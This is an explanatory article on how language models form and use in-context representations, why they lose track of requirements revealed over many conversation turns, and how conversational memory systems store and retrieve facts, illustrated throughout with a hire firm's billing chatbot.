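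Their experiment with the days of the week is closer to the case of "closed", because the days also have a firm meaning already. Models represent the days in a circle, in calendar order. When the researchers shuffled the days around a new ring and showed the model pairs of neighbours from it, the calendar order remained in the two strongest directions of the activations, and the new order appeared in the next two. Given enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new order. A model might likewise represent the expert's sense of "closed" alongside the ordinary sense, and could then revert to the ordinary one.

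### Is the grid only a by-product?

A model can predict the next step of a walk without any map. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the main results on the same model and offered a simpler explanation. The attention step in each layer has several units, called heads, that work in parallel. Previous-token heads copy information about the preceding word into each word's position. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and pick up whatever followed it. For example, if "sun" once followed "plane", the two kinds of head together predict "sun" the next time "plane" appears. In a random walk, this prediction is always valid because consecutive words are neighbours.

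Arditi tested the explanation by switching off 32 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads at a time. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to about 0.40 without the 32 strongest induction heads, and to about 0.30 without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. It fell only to about 0.85 without 32 heads chosen at random from outside those two groups. The grid in the activations remained without the induction heads but broke up without the previous-token heads.

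A toy calculation suggests why. Arditi gave each of the sixteen words a random list of 4,096 numbers, and a plot of the lists showed no pattern. Arditi then added to each word's list the average of its neighbours' lists, and doing this just once produced a clear grid. Previous-token heads do something similar, because the preceding word in a walk is always a neighbour. The grid could therefore be a side effect of copying, with no role of its own in the prediction. Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it, but they assumed a copier that could name a valid neighbour as soon as a word had appeared once or twice, and a less reliable copier would improve more slowly.

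Arditi acknowledges that this explanation also has gaps. Real heads transform what they copy, and previous-token heads work from the start of the walk, whereas the grid becomes clear only late. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying is only part of the explanation. They used walks that mixed two different graphs (a graph is any set of points with connections between them, such as the grid). At intermediate mixtures, the model encoded both graphs at once, in separate directions of its activations, which is hard to explain if it only recalls pairs of words. When they transplanted late-layer activations from one run to another, the model's preference for one of the graphs transferred almost completely. They think the model copies and infers structure in parallel.

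This matters for the hire firm because a chatbot can seem to understand the business just by copying. If the expert has said "late fees stop when the hire closes", the chatbot can repeat that correctly in a summary without connecting it to disputes. Only a question whose answer isn't stated in the text can show whether the chatbot has made that connection.

### Representations that the model does not use

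Lepori and colleagues designed such a question. They worked with four open-weights models: Google's Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion weights) and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The hidden structures were grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. They first confirmed that the models' activations came to mirror these structures, although in some cases the pattern formed early in the text and later decayed.

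In their first experiment, the models still had to give only the next word, but the position of the walk varied. In the prefilled condition, the walk appeared in what looked like the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continued it. In the instruction condition, the same kind of walk appeared in the user's message, and the model gave the next word in its reply. The only real difference was a short delay, made up of the few tokens that mark the change of speaker. The models reliably named a valid word in the prefilled condition but struggled to do so in the instruction condition.

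The models' activations mirrored the structure about equally well in both conditions, and where they differed slightly, the instruction condition was better. So the models had not formed a poorer map of the structure when it came from the user. Longer walks, of 1,500 tokens, did not help. In a chat, everything the expert says arrives in the user's messages, as in the instruction condition.

The second experiment, called adaptive world modelling, gives the model a task it cannot do by copying. After the walk, the model sees pairs of words that follow an unstated rule. With the grid above and the rule "two squares down", the pairs might be apple and box, bird and sand, car and sun, egg and mango, house and rock, milk and math. Given "plane", the model should then answer "code". The two words never appear side by side in a walk, so the model has to know that sun is below plane and code is below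 sun. This task is a small version of the first test for a domain model.

All four models did badly. Their best results were on the 4-by-4 grid, where they were right about 40% of the time on both the one-step and two-step rules. Guessing would do nearly as well. For the one-step rule, a solver that named any neighbour it had seen in the walk would be right a third of the time. For the two-step rule, so would a solver that picked any unused word, because the six pairs and the question use thirteen of the sixteen words and leave only opera, code and phone.

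Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the models failed because they could not work out the rule from the pairs, even if they knew the grid. They replaced the walk with a list of coordinates and the word at each one. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models got more than 75% right on the 4-by-4 grid, so working out the rule was not the main obstacle.

The activations suggested that the problem lay in the map itself. The grid was clear in the activations for the words of the walk but much fainter, as measured by Dirichlet energy, for the same words in the example pairs that followed. The model had built a map from the walk but largely failed to carry it over to the pairs, where it was needed. Showing the models three solved versions of the task first, on a 5-by-5 grid with every word in the same place, did not help.

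A representation is inert when the model has encoded information but doesn't use it to produce its answer. Researchers can show that the information is there by training a small program, called a probe, to read it from the model's activations. To show that the model uses the information, they have to alter the representation and see whether the answer changes. In the hire firm example, the model would already have encoded what the expert said, so improving how it takes in information would not fix this kind of failure.

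### How written reasoning can help

The open-weights models had to answer immediately, which makes the task hard. Many chatbots now use reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to four frontier reasoning models of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Each saw a walk of 1,500 words, and the Gemini models could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Many did markedly better than the open-weights models, and some were fairly successful with lines, but accuracy collapsed on the grids.

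When given an explicit description of the grid, both Gemini models made almost no mistakes, so they could work out the rule and apply it. The researchers then asked them to describe the structure behind a walk. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the descriptions, including its own, and accepted any that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if the words were in the wrong squares. By this generous standard, the Gemini models did well but not perfectly. Telling models the grid's size at the start and hinting at the kind of rule improved their results on the main task, but they still made errors. The models seem to have difficulty turning a long list of observations into a map they can work with.

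Written reasoning can help because it turns the hard version of the task into the easy one. If a model writes "plane is next to car, milk, opera and sun" and so on until it has placed every word, it has produced the explicit description itself. It can then use that text in the rest of its reply, and models use stated facts much better than facts they have only encoded. This is consistent with the reply from Byrnes's critics that a model can write down one conclusion and continue from there. But a mistake in the written map will spoil everything that the model derives from it.

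When Lepori and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning, it usually did worse. But Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no written reasoning at all. They speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal map, which was better than its faulty written reasoning.

The hire firm should have the chatbot write out its current definitions before using them. For example, it might write, "A hire is closed when the firm has sent the invoice and the customer does not dispute it." The chatbot can then apply this definition to late fees and deposits. The expert can also read it and object, which nobody can do with a representation inside the model.

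### Worked examples, and models of 2026

Stronger models have appeared since those experiments. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues repeated the task, but first showed the model up to 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, pairs and answers. The words, this time names of fruit, were in different places in every demonstration, so the model could not copy a location from one to the next. With no demonstrations, the set-up matches that of Lepori and colleagues, except that the walks were much shorter, at 48 to 80 words.

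Performance improved on nine models from seven families. Three of them, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, were closed models. The researchers told these three to reply with a single word and turned off their written reasoning, except for Gemini's, which they set to low. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80%. A current model can thus solve much of the task without written reasoning if it has first seen demonstrations.

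However, much of the gain comes from ruling out words. The demonstrations teach a model that the answer is never a word it has already seen in the pairs, which narrows sixteen candidates to three. Matsutani and colleagues showed this by shuffling the final walk so that it gave no reliable information about the grid. Three small Qwen3 models did nearly as well with the shuffled walk as with the real one. The closed models did clearly worse with it, so they must have been using the grid as well. Among answers that were one of the three remaining candidates, models with demonstrations were right more than a third of the time, and the closed models were right far more often than the smallest model.

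A probe could read the grid from the Qwen3 models' activations equally well with no demonstrations and with 32, so the demonstrations did not improve the models' map of the grid. They shifted it into different directions of the activations, from which the later layers could apparently read it more easily. In the middle and later layers, the models also attended relatively more to the walk and less to the example pairs.

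Matsutani and colleagues tested whether the models used the map by removing the directions that carried the grid. They compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions of the same size. The extra harm to the correct answer was greater when the model had seen demonstrations. They describe the models' use of the map in that case as greater, "though still partial". This suggests that a model can leave a representation unused with one prompt but start using it when other text is added to the context.

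Demonstrations on grids of other shapes also helped, as did demonstrations in quite different tasks: choosing the next action on a web page, naming a legal move in the board game Othello, and solving the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured patterns. The puzzle results are weak evidence because the models solved so few puzzles completely that the researchers counted correct squares instead, and copying the input pattern gets more than half the squares right.

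Nobody seems to have tried this when drawing out a specification, but it would take little effort. The prompt could include two or three earlier projects from other firms, each with the expert's remarks, a question that depended on combining them, and the right answer. The model might learn a shortcut from the format, though, as it did when it learned to cross out fruit.

### How far a grid of words resembles a hire firm

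In both the grid and the hire business, unlike in most tests, familiar words take on relations that the model could not have learned in training, and it must combine these relations to get an answer. The two differ in most other respects, and some of these differences make the hire business easier for the model.

The rules an expert states in sentences are closer to the list of coordinates, which the models handled much better than the random walk. The walk resembles the knowledge that experts never put into words, which an analyst picks up from how they talk about one case after another. For example, a hire clerk might mention in passing a dozen disputes that each took more than a week to settle, without ever saying that disputes are slow. A chatbot will probably do better with stated rules than with this unstated knowledge.

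A model also already has meanings for the words of a real domain. It associates invoices, disputes and deposits with one another before the conversation starts, and Lampinen and colleagues found that models reason better about familiar terms than about nonsense words. The drawback is that these associations remain when the context supplies new ones. In the days-of-the-week example, the usual order was still present and was stronger than the new one.

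A grid has a single kind of relation, which has no exceptions and never changes. Matsutani and colleagues say that their definition of a world model covers only static structure of this kind. They borrow a distinction from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas between a map and an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets that also shows how things move. The hire business needs something like an orrery, because its rules depend on the order in which a hire goes out, becomes overdue, is invoiced and perhaps is disputed. A language model that could use every grid perfectly might still apply these rules poorly.

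Park et al., Lepori et al. and Matsutani et al. also keep each grid fixed throughout its walk. The expert's late remark about disputes is more like moving "plane" to another square halfway through the walk without announcing it. The earlier steps stay in the context but describe the old grid, so a model that copies from them will give outdated answers.

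## Why models lose track when requirements arrive over many turns

By the time the hire firm's expert mentions disputes, the chatbot may already have drafted a billing rule. Researchers have studied this kind of situation by giving a model the same information either all at once or a piece at a time, and comparing the results.

### One instruction in several pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, took instructions from standard tests and split them into short pieces, which they call shards. (The paper first appeared as a preprint in May 2025.) One of their examples is a school mathematics problem about a boy called Jay, which they split like this:

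1. The user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth shard, the natural answer is three hours. The fifth shard changes it to five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving Jay with a net gain of only twelve an hour. A model that has already answered "three hours" then has to revise that answer.

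A language model split each instruction into shards and reworded them. The researchers then checked that combining the shards in one message, even in shuffled order, still produced at least 80% of the original instruction's score. They also reviewed every set of shards by hand.

GPT-4o-mini played the human side of each conversation as a simulated user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one shard per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. If the tested model asked about a detail, the simulated user could reply with the shard that answered the question. Nobody told the tested model that more information would follow. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, and the best answer counted. This scoring favours the longer conversations, because a model can make several attempts.

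The experiment compared three conditions:

- Full: the model receives the original instruction in one message.
- Concatenated: it receives all the shards in one message, as a list.
- Sharded: it receives one shard at a time. The early requests are therefore underspecified, meaning that they leave open details on which the right answer depends.

The concatenated condition shows whether splitting and rewording the instructions lowered scores. Laban and colleagues ran about 600 instructions ten times in each condition on 15 models from eight developers, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Newer models have since superseded all 15. The strongest of the 15 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored as follows out of 100.

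| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were on average 39% lower in the sharded condition than in the full condition. This is a relative drop, such as from 90 to 55. In the concatenated condition, the models kept 95.1% of their score in the full condition, so the rewording explains very little of the loss.

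In a further test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight shards each. Both models became much less reliable even with only two shards.

### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and colleagues also asked whether the models had become worse at the tasks or only less consistent. For each instruction they took the ten scores and computed

A = S₉₀  and  U = S₉₀ − S₁₀

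where S₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the scores and S₁₀ is the 10th. They call A aptitude, since it shows how well the model does in its better runs. U is unreliability, the gap between good runs and bad ones.

Two models could both average 60% on ten instructions in different ways. The first might solve six every time and the other four never, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. The second might solve nine in six or seven runs out of ten and always fail the tenth, which gives an aptitude and an unreliability of 90. The tested models were more like the second. Between the full and sharded conditions, their aptitude fell by 16% on average, while their unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction averaged about 50 points.

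On a pass-or-fail task, a model gets full marks for aptitude if it succeeds in just two of ten runs. The small fall in aptitude therefore means that the models could still solve most of the tasks occasionally, but it doesn't explain why the other runs failed. A successful demonstration can mislead, because a chatbot might produce the right billing rule when the hire firm tries it out and the wrong one from the same messages a day later.

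Unreliability was still about 30 points with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at the least random setting. Replies still vary slightly at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can alter everything after it.

### What goes wrong in the conversations

Laban and colleagues found four patterns in the records of these conversations.

The models answered too early, when they still had to guess at whatever the user hadn't mentioned yet. In the programming and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Timing may not explain the whole difference, since a model may answer sooner on instructions that are difficult for some other reason. In the other four tasks, the models usually attempted an answer at once.

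The models also kept parts of their earlier attempts that they should have discarded. In most tasks the answers grew with each attempt, and the last ones were 20 to 300% longer than answers to a single complete message. Even the correct programs were 27% longer. If a chatbot at the hire firm had to write a late-fee rule before it was given the definition of "closed", it would probably write that fees stop when the machine comes back. Once told about invoices, it might add "or when the firm sends the invoice", and later "unless the customer disputes it". The resulting rule looks thorough but still stops the fees when the machine returns, which the expert never said, so it gives the wrong answer for a machine that is back in the yard with its invoice in dispute.

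Information from the middle of a conversation had less influence. In the summary task, the user added documents with each message. In summaries written after the eighth message, 20% of citations were to documents from that message and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to documents from the second and third.

Finally, longer replies were associated with worse results. In five of the six tasks, a model's conversations with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50% higher than those with the longest. Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the other models did, and their scores fell just as much.

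Most of these patterns involve the model's own earlier replies, which become part of its context. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much harm those replies do, using much the same tasks with five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. After each conversation, they replayed the user's messages with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average.

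The requirements in the replay are still spread over the same messages, so much of the loss may come from the spreading itself. But the test doesn't isolate this effect, because replacing the replies also removes useful work, and a user's "yes" can't be interpreted without the question it answered.

Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final result, though most individual replacements made no difference. Some of these improvements were probably luck, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and the researchers had picked only conversations that went badly. A single bad reply can apparently ruin a conversation, but it is hard to predict which one will.

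When Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, the scores did not drop. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones. The researchers expect the worst losses when a model has to produce something from several requirements and each new requirement can alter the whole. Writing a specification is very much this kind of task.

### Requests that change as well as grow

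In the sharded conversations, the user only ever adds information. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested nine newer models in July 2026 on conversations in which the request also changes. They treat a request as a task together with its details, such as finding a restaurant in New York, and allow three kinds of change:

- Reveal: the user adds a detail, for example that they are vegan.
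- Revise: the user replaces a detail, asking for Brooklyn instead of New York.
- Switch: the user moves to a related task that shares some of the details, such as booking a table.

The expert's remark about disputes changes the definition of "closed", so it is a revision, even though it sounds like a reveal. If the expert then stops explaining the rules and asks for test cases, that is a switch.

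Tack and colleagues built each conversation backwards from a problem with a known answer. They used the problem as the user's final request and invented a history leading up to it, including wrong details that the user later corrected and earlier tasks that the user abandoned. They could then score the final answer with the original test's checker. In the main experiment, the user made each kind of change twice, for a total of six changes in up to seven messages.

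The problems came from four datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K, 200 problems), database queries (BIRD-SQL, 100), questions that need a long search through documents (BrowseComp+, 100) and faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified, 50). Each cell in the table shows the percentage correct when the model received the whole problem in one message, followed by the percentage correct after six changes.

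| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
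| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The drop depends heavily on the task. GPT 5.5 lost 18.5 points on mathematics, which looks like the easiest task here. It lost six points on software faults, a difference of three problems in a set of only 50.

The three zeros are poor evidence that the models misunderstood the request. In the software task, a model could use its tools, such as searching files or running tests, up to 100 times per message. GPT 5.1 and several others reached this limit before finishing, mostly by looking through the files. Tack and colleagues had raised the limit to 200 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which tended to reach it. These models did work inefficiently when the request kept changing.

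Tack and colleagues also tested the kinds of change separately, with two of each. These are the results for GPT 5.5:

| Changes | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Reveals and revisions did little harm except on the search task. Switches did much more harm on mathematics and database queries, and models did even worse when further changes followed a switch. The number of messages alone did not explain the drop. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on mathematics in a four-message conversation with one change of each kind, and 87.5% when the user added three messages that only repeated things. It scored 82.0% with six changes in seven messages.

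In another test, the researchers asked GPT 5.1 after each message to state what the user currently wanted. A separate model judged its answers correct 98% of the time after two reveals, 96% after two revisions and 82% after two switches. A recent model can usually give the latest version of a detail when asked.

This is encouraging for the hire firm, but the revisions in these tests are easier to handle than the expert's. Each replaces one value with another, and the simulated user announces the change with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that". The expert mentions disputes without any such signal, and the chatbot has to work out which rules the remark affects.

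### Do the models misread the request?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models remain able to do the tasks and fail because they misread what the user wants. Training rewards a model for being helpful, so when a request is vague, the model guesses what a typical user would mean and answers that. Liu and colleagues separate the reading of a request from the work itself:

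P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation so far, R is a correct response, and I is a possible intention of the user. The sum is over all possible intentions. P(I | C) is the probability that the model infers intention I from the conversation, and P(R | I) is the probability that it responds correctly after inferring I.

Suppose the chatbot has an 80% chance of taking "closed" in the expert's corrected sense. With that reading it writes a correct billing rule 95% of the time. With a wrong reading, it still gets the rule right by accident 10% of the time. Its overall chance of success is

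0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.78

A model that never made a mistake after reading the request correctly would reach only 0.82. Raising the chance of a correct reading to 95% would give about 0.91, so in this example improving the reading helps more.

The formula assumes, as Liu and colleagues state, that once the model has the right intention, the rest of the conversation makes no difference. But Laban and colleagues' results suggest that earlier turns can still lower performance after the user has spelled everything out. In one variant of their experiment, the user restated every shard at the end of a failed conversation. GPT-4o then scored 76.6% across four tasks, compared with 90.9% when the same list opened a new conversation. In the example, if text from earlier drafts reduced the chance of success with the right reading from 95% to 85%, the total would fall from 78% to 70%.

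Liu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that larger models and better training cannot close the gap on their own, because users leave out information that no model can recover from the conversation. A larger model would only get better at guessing what the average user wants.

This is correct for things the user never says. The hire firm's expert has not said whether returning a machine stops the late fees, so a model of any size would have to ask. But it can't explain the results that Liu and colleagues studied. By the last turn of a failed sharded conversation, the user has revealed every shard, and models given the same shards in one message scored almost as well as they did with the original instruction. Liu and colleagues remark that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how to apply them. Their remedy, described below, works mainly from the text of the conversation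 and recovers more than half of the loss, which it could not do if the information were missing.

As further evidence, they say that the "relative performance degradation" in Laban and colleagues' data is about 60% for models of every size. But that figure is the share of their scores that the models kept. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sharded scores in the table above average 64.5% of its full scores, so it lost 35.5%. Across all 15 models, the average share kept is 61%, which matches the reported fall of 39%.

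They are right that size made little difference among those models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights kept 62.5% of its score, nearly as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But as Laban and colleagues point out, weak models had less to lose. A pattern among one year's models also doesn't rule out that later models will do better.

Later results suggest that both size and training can help. Tack and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT 5.4 on mathematics. All three scored about the same with a single message, but the score of the smallest, GPT 5.4 nano, dropped far more than the others when the request changed. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, for fewer than 50 steps on conversations with changing requests. Its score on these conversations rose from 64% to 76%, and its single-message score did not fall. The training conversations came from the same mathematics dataset as the test, so this is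 only preliminary evidence.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a method that trains a model to hold back its answer while information is still arriving, and then to answer as it would have if the whole request had come at once. The method is similar to the self-distillation that Shenfeld and colleagues used for new facts. The paper tests it on five models, including versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and calls this kind of failure "largely closeable".

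It is harder to say how badly current models do when the user only adds information, because the results depend a good deal on how researchers set up the conversation. Liu and colleagues repeated the sharded experiment with GPT-5.2, putting the shards in a logical order to rule out confusion about the order. The model's mathematics score fell from 94.5% to 69.6%. Tack and colleagues combined reveals, revisions and switches, which should be harder, but found that the same model fell only from 99.0% to 83.0%. One likely reason for the larger drop in the sharded experiment is that the opening message states only the goal, which invites more guessing.

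### Recaps, restarts and rewritten requests

The same three papers tested several remedies. In the table, "many turns" is the score with no remedy, and "one message" is the score when the model had the complete request from the start. All scores are percentages.

| Remedy | Source | Model | Many turns | With remedy | One message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that details may be missing | Laban and colleagues | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 60.2 | 93.0 |
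| Repeat all earlier requirements in every message | Laban and colleagues | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 |
| Restate everything once, at the end | Laban and colleagues | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 |
| Start a new conversation with the full list | Laban and colleagues | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 90.9 | 93.0 |
| Summarise the conversation | Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 54.7 | 86.9 |
| Save and retrieve facts (the Mem0 memory system) | Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
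| Have a mediator rewrite the request | Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Have a mediator rewrite the request | Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 |
| Restate the current request in every message, after two switches | Tack and colleagues | GPT 5.5 | 65 | 75 | 80 |

(Liu and colleagues print 92.7 as GPT-5.2's score for one message, but the four task scores they list average 91.1.)

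Warning the model barely helps. Recaps help more, but the most effective one in Laban and colleagues' tests is unrealistic. It comes after the last requirement, which nobody can identify in advance in a real conversation, and it tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong. Even then, it fixed only about four in ten of the failed conversations.

Tack and colleagues had the simulator supply a perfect recap, with outdated details removed. This helped GPT 5.5 considerably, and the five-point gap that remained may not mean much on a set of 100 questions. They also tried asking the model to list the conditions that apply before it answers. This helped less, but it doesn't require someone who already knows the correct list. It is much like having the hire firm's chatbot write out its current definitions before using them.

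Starting again looks best by a wide margin, but its figure in the table comes from the concatenated condition, so nobody abandoned a conversation and carried its contents into a new one. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the chatbot to gather everything the user has said and pasting the result into a fresh chat. They mention that users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, already advise each other to open new conversations often. A user with time can also try again with the same information, since the results vary so much from run to run.

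All this depends on the list being complete and correct, and a model that has lost track of a conversation may not be the best choice to write it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a plain summary hardly helped GPT-4o-mini and made its database queries worse. The hire firm's expert should read the list before anyone uses it. A written specification that the firm keeps up to date would serve the same purpose more permanently.

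The mediator automates the restart. It is a language model that reads the whole conversation and writes a complete request in the user's voice, and the assistant receives only that request. To prepare it, Liu and colleagues gave another model five examples per task, each pairing a failed conversation with the complete instruction that would have succeeded, and that model wrote a short list of rules for the mediator. One of the printed rules is to take facts only from the user and ignore what the assistant said. This rule may be why the mediator did much better than a plain summary, which can include the assistant's guesses as well as the user's requirements, but Liu and colleagues did not test the rules one by one.

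Liu and colleagues describe the rules as a record of how a particular user expresses things. But the rules they print would suit almost anybody, and they concede that the simulated users in current tests all behave similarly. The results therefore show that rewriting a request helps, but leave open whether a mediator can learn one expert's habits of speech. The mediator also introduces a new risk, because the assistant never sees the conversation. If the mediator overlooks the remark about disputes, the assistant cannot notice it.

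### Would real people correct the mistakes?

All of these experiments used simulated users, and Liu and colleagues object that those in the sharded experiment are "lazy". When the model makes a wrong assumption, the simulated user usually ignores it and reveals the next shard. The model may then treat the lack of objection as agreement, as a human listener might. Laban and colleagues' simulated user did correct the model, but rarely. A real person who knows about the melting snowballs would probably object as soon as they read "three hours".

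The objection is partly right. GPT 5.5 lost only two or three points on mathematics and database queries when the user explicitly corrected earlier details, so current models seem to handle clear corrections well. But those users were correcting their own statements, and none of these papers tested how well a model gives up its own assumption when a user challenges it.

Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse than their simulated ones. Their simulated user always revealed everything by the end, never misunderstood a term and never gave up in frustration. They cite a study by Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in which real people hired to pass on complete instructions through a chat window did so only 34% of the time.

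Both sides may be right about different users. A user who can recognise a wrong answer, such as a programmer who runs the code and sees it fail, will often put the conversation right. The hire firm's expert knows the business but may never have read a billing specification, and could easily miss a rule that stops late fees when the machine comes back.

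## What is kept between conversations

Suppose the hire firm's expert does catch the mistake, and by Friday the chatbot has every rule right. When someone at the firm starts a new conversation on Monday, any information the chatbot has about this firm must come from conversational memory.

### From a remark to a note and back

The expert's remark about disputes passes through four steps before it can affect Monday's answers.

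1. Selection: the software, usually with the help of a language model, picks out what is worth saving. Some systems skip this step and keep everything.
2. Storage: the software writes the material somewhere outside the model.
3. Retrieval: when a new question arrives, the software searches the store for material that seems relevant.
4. Re-entry: the software pastes what it found into the context.

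Systems differ most in the form in which they store things.

| Form | What the store might hold about disputes |
|---|---|
| Raw transcript | The expert's whole answer, including the unrelated question that prompted it |
| Summary | "We discussed when a hire closes and some exceptions" |
| List of facts | "A disputed invoice does not close a hire" |
| Graph | A link from "dispute" to "invoice" and another from "invoice" to "hire" |
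| Files the model writes | A page headed "When is a hire closed?", which the model can later edit |

Among the systems researchers test most often, Mem0 extracts facts, Cognee builds a graph, and MemoryOS combines a searchable store with a user profile that goes into every context.

For retrieval, most systems compare the question with each stored item. The keyword method BM25 ranks items by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The other common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, write retrieval and answering as

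M′ = Retrieve(M; q)  and  a = LLM(q, M′)

where M is the set of stored notes, q is the question, M′ is the selection of notes and a is the answer. The search has to choose the notes before the language model sees them, although the model is the only part of the system that could work out why a note matters.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, the model writes private reasoning before it replies, and the software keeps this reasoning in the conversation history. If the history of a single conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that compaction and memory are functionally the same, because in both cases a model writes compressed information for a later run to use. The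 essay also describes a personal setup for software projects, in which every new Claude agent receives a concise file called Claude.md that points to longer documentation the agent can search when it needs to.

### Why a search misses the rule about late fees

Suppose the store holds four notes from Friday:

- A hire closes when the firm sends the invoice.
- Late fees on an overdue hire stop when the hire closes.
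- A disputed invoice does not close a hire.
- The accounts office answers disputes about invoices.

On Monday, a clerk asks the chatbot what to tell a customer who disputes the invoice for a digger. If the search returns two notes, they will probably be the last two, because both mention disputes and invoices. The note on late fees mentions neither. The chatbot replies that the hire is still open and that the accounts office will be in touch. This is correct, but nobody warns the customer that she owes more for every day the office takes. If the clerk then tests the chatbot's memory by asking when late fees stop, the search will find the right note, and the memory will seem to work.

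Li, Du and colleagues measured this difference. In each of their 125 tasks, a user mentions a personal fact, such as an allergy to tree nuts, and after 38 other sessions asks for something the fact should affect, such as a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. Six memory systems, each tested with two kinds of embedding, recalled the fact in 76 to 100% of tasks when asked for it directly. When asked the indirect question, none applied the fact in more than 14.4% of tasks. The same model, GPT-5-mini, applied the fact in 84.0% of tasks when the researchers put it in the context. In the failed runs, the fact had rarely reached the context.

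Searching repeatedly did not help. One system that could take up to fifteen steps scored only 4.8% and 7.2%. Suppose a user who has a cat asks about lilies as a table decoration. A search for "what could make lilies dangerous to this user" doesn't resemble a note about a cat. The system has to connect lilies with cats first and then check whether the user has one.

A very simple method did much better, scoring 68.8%. After each session, a model rewrote a single file of at most 200 lines, and the software put the whole file into every context. MemoryOS also keeps a profile in every context but scored 14.4% at best, so what goes into the profile evidently matters a great deal.

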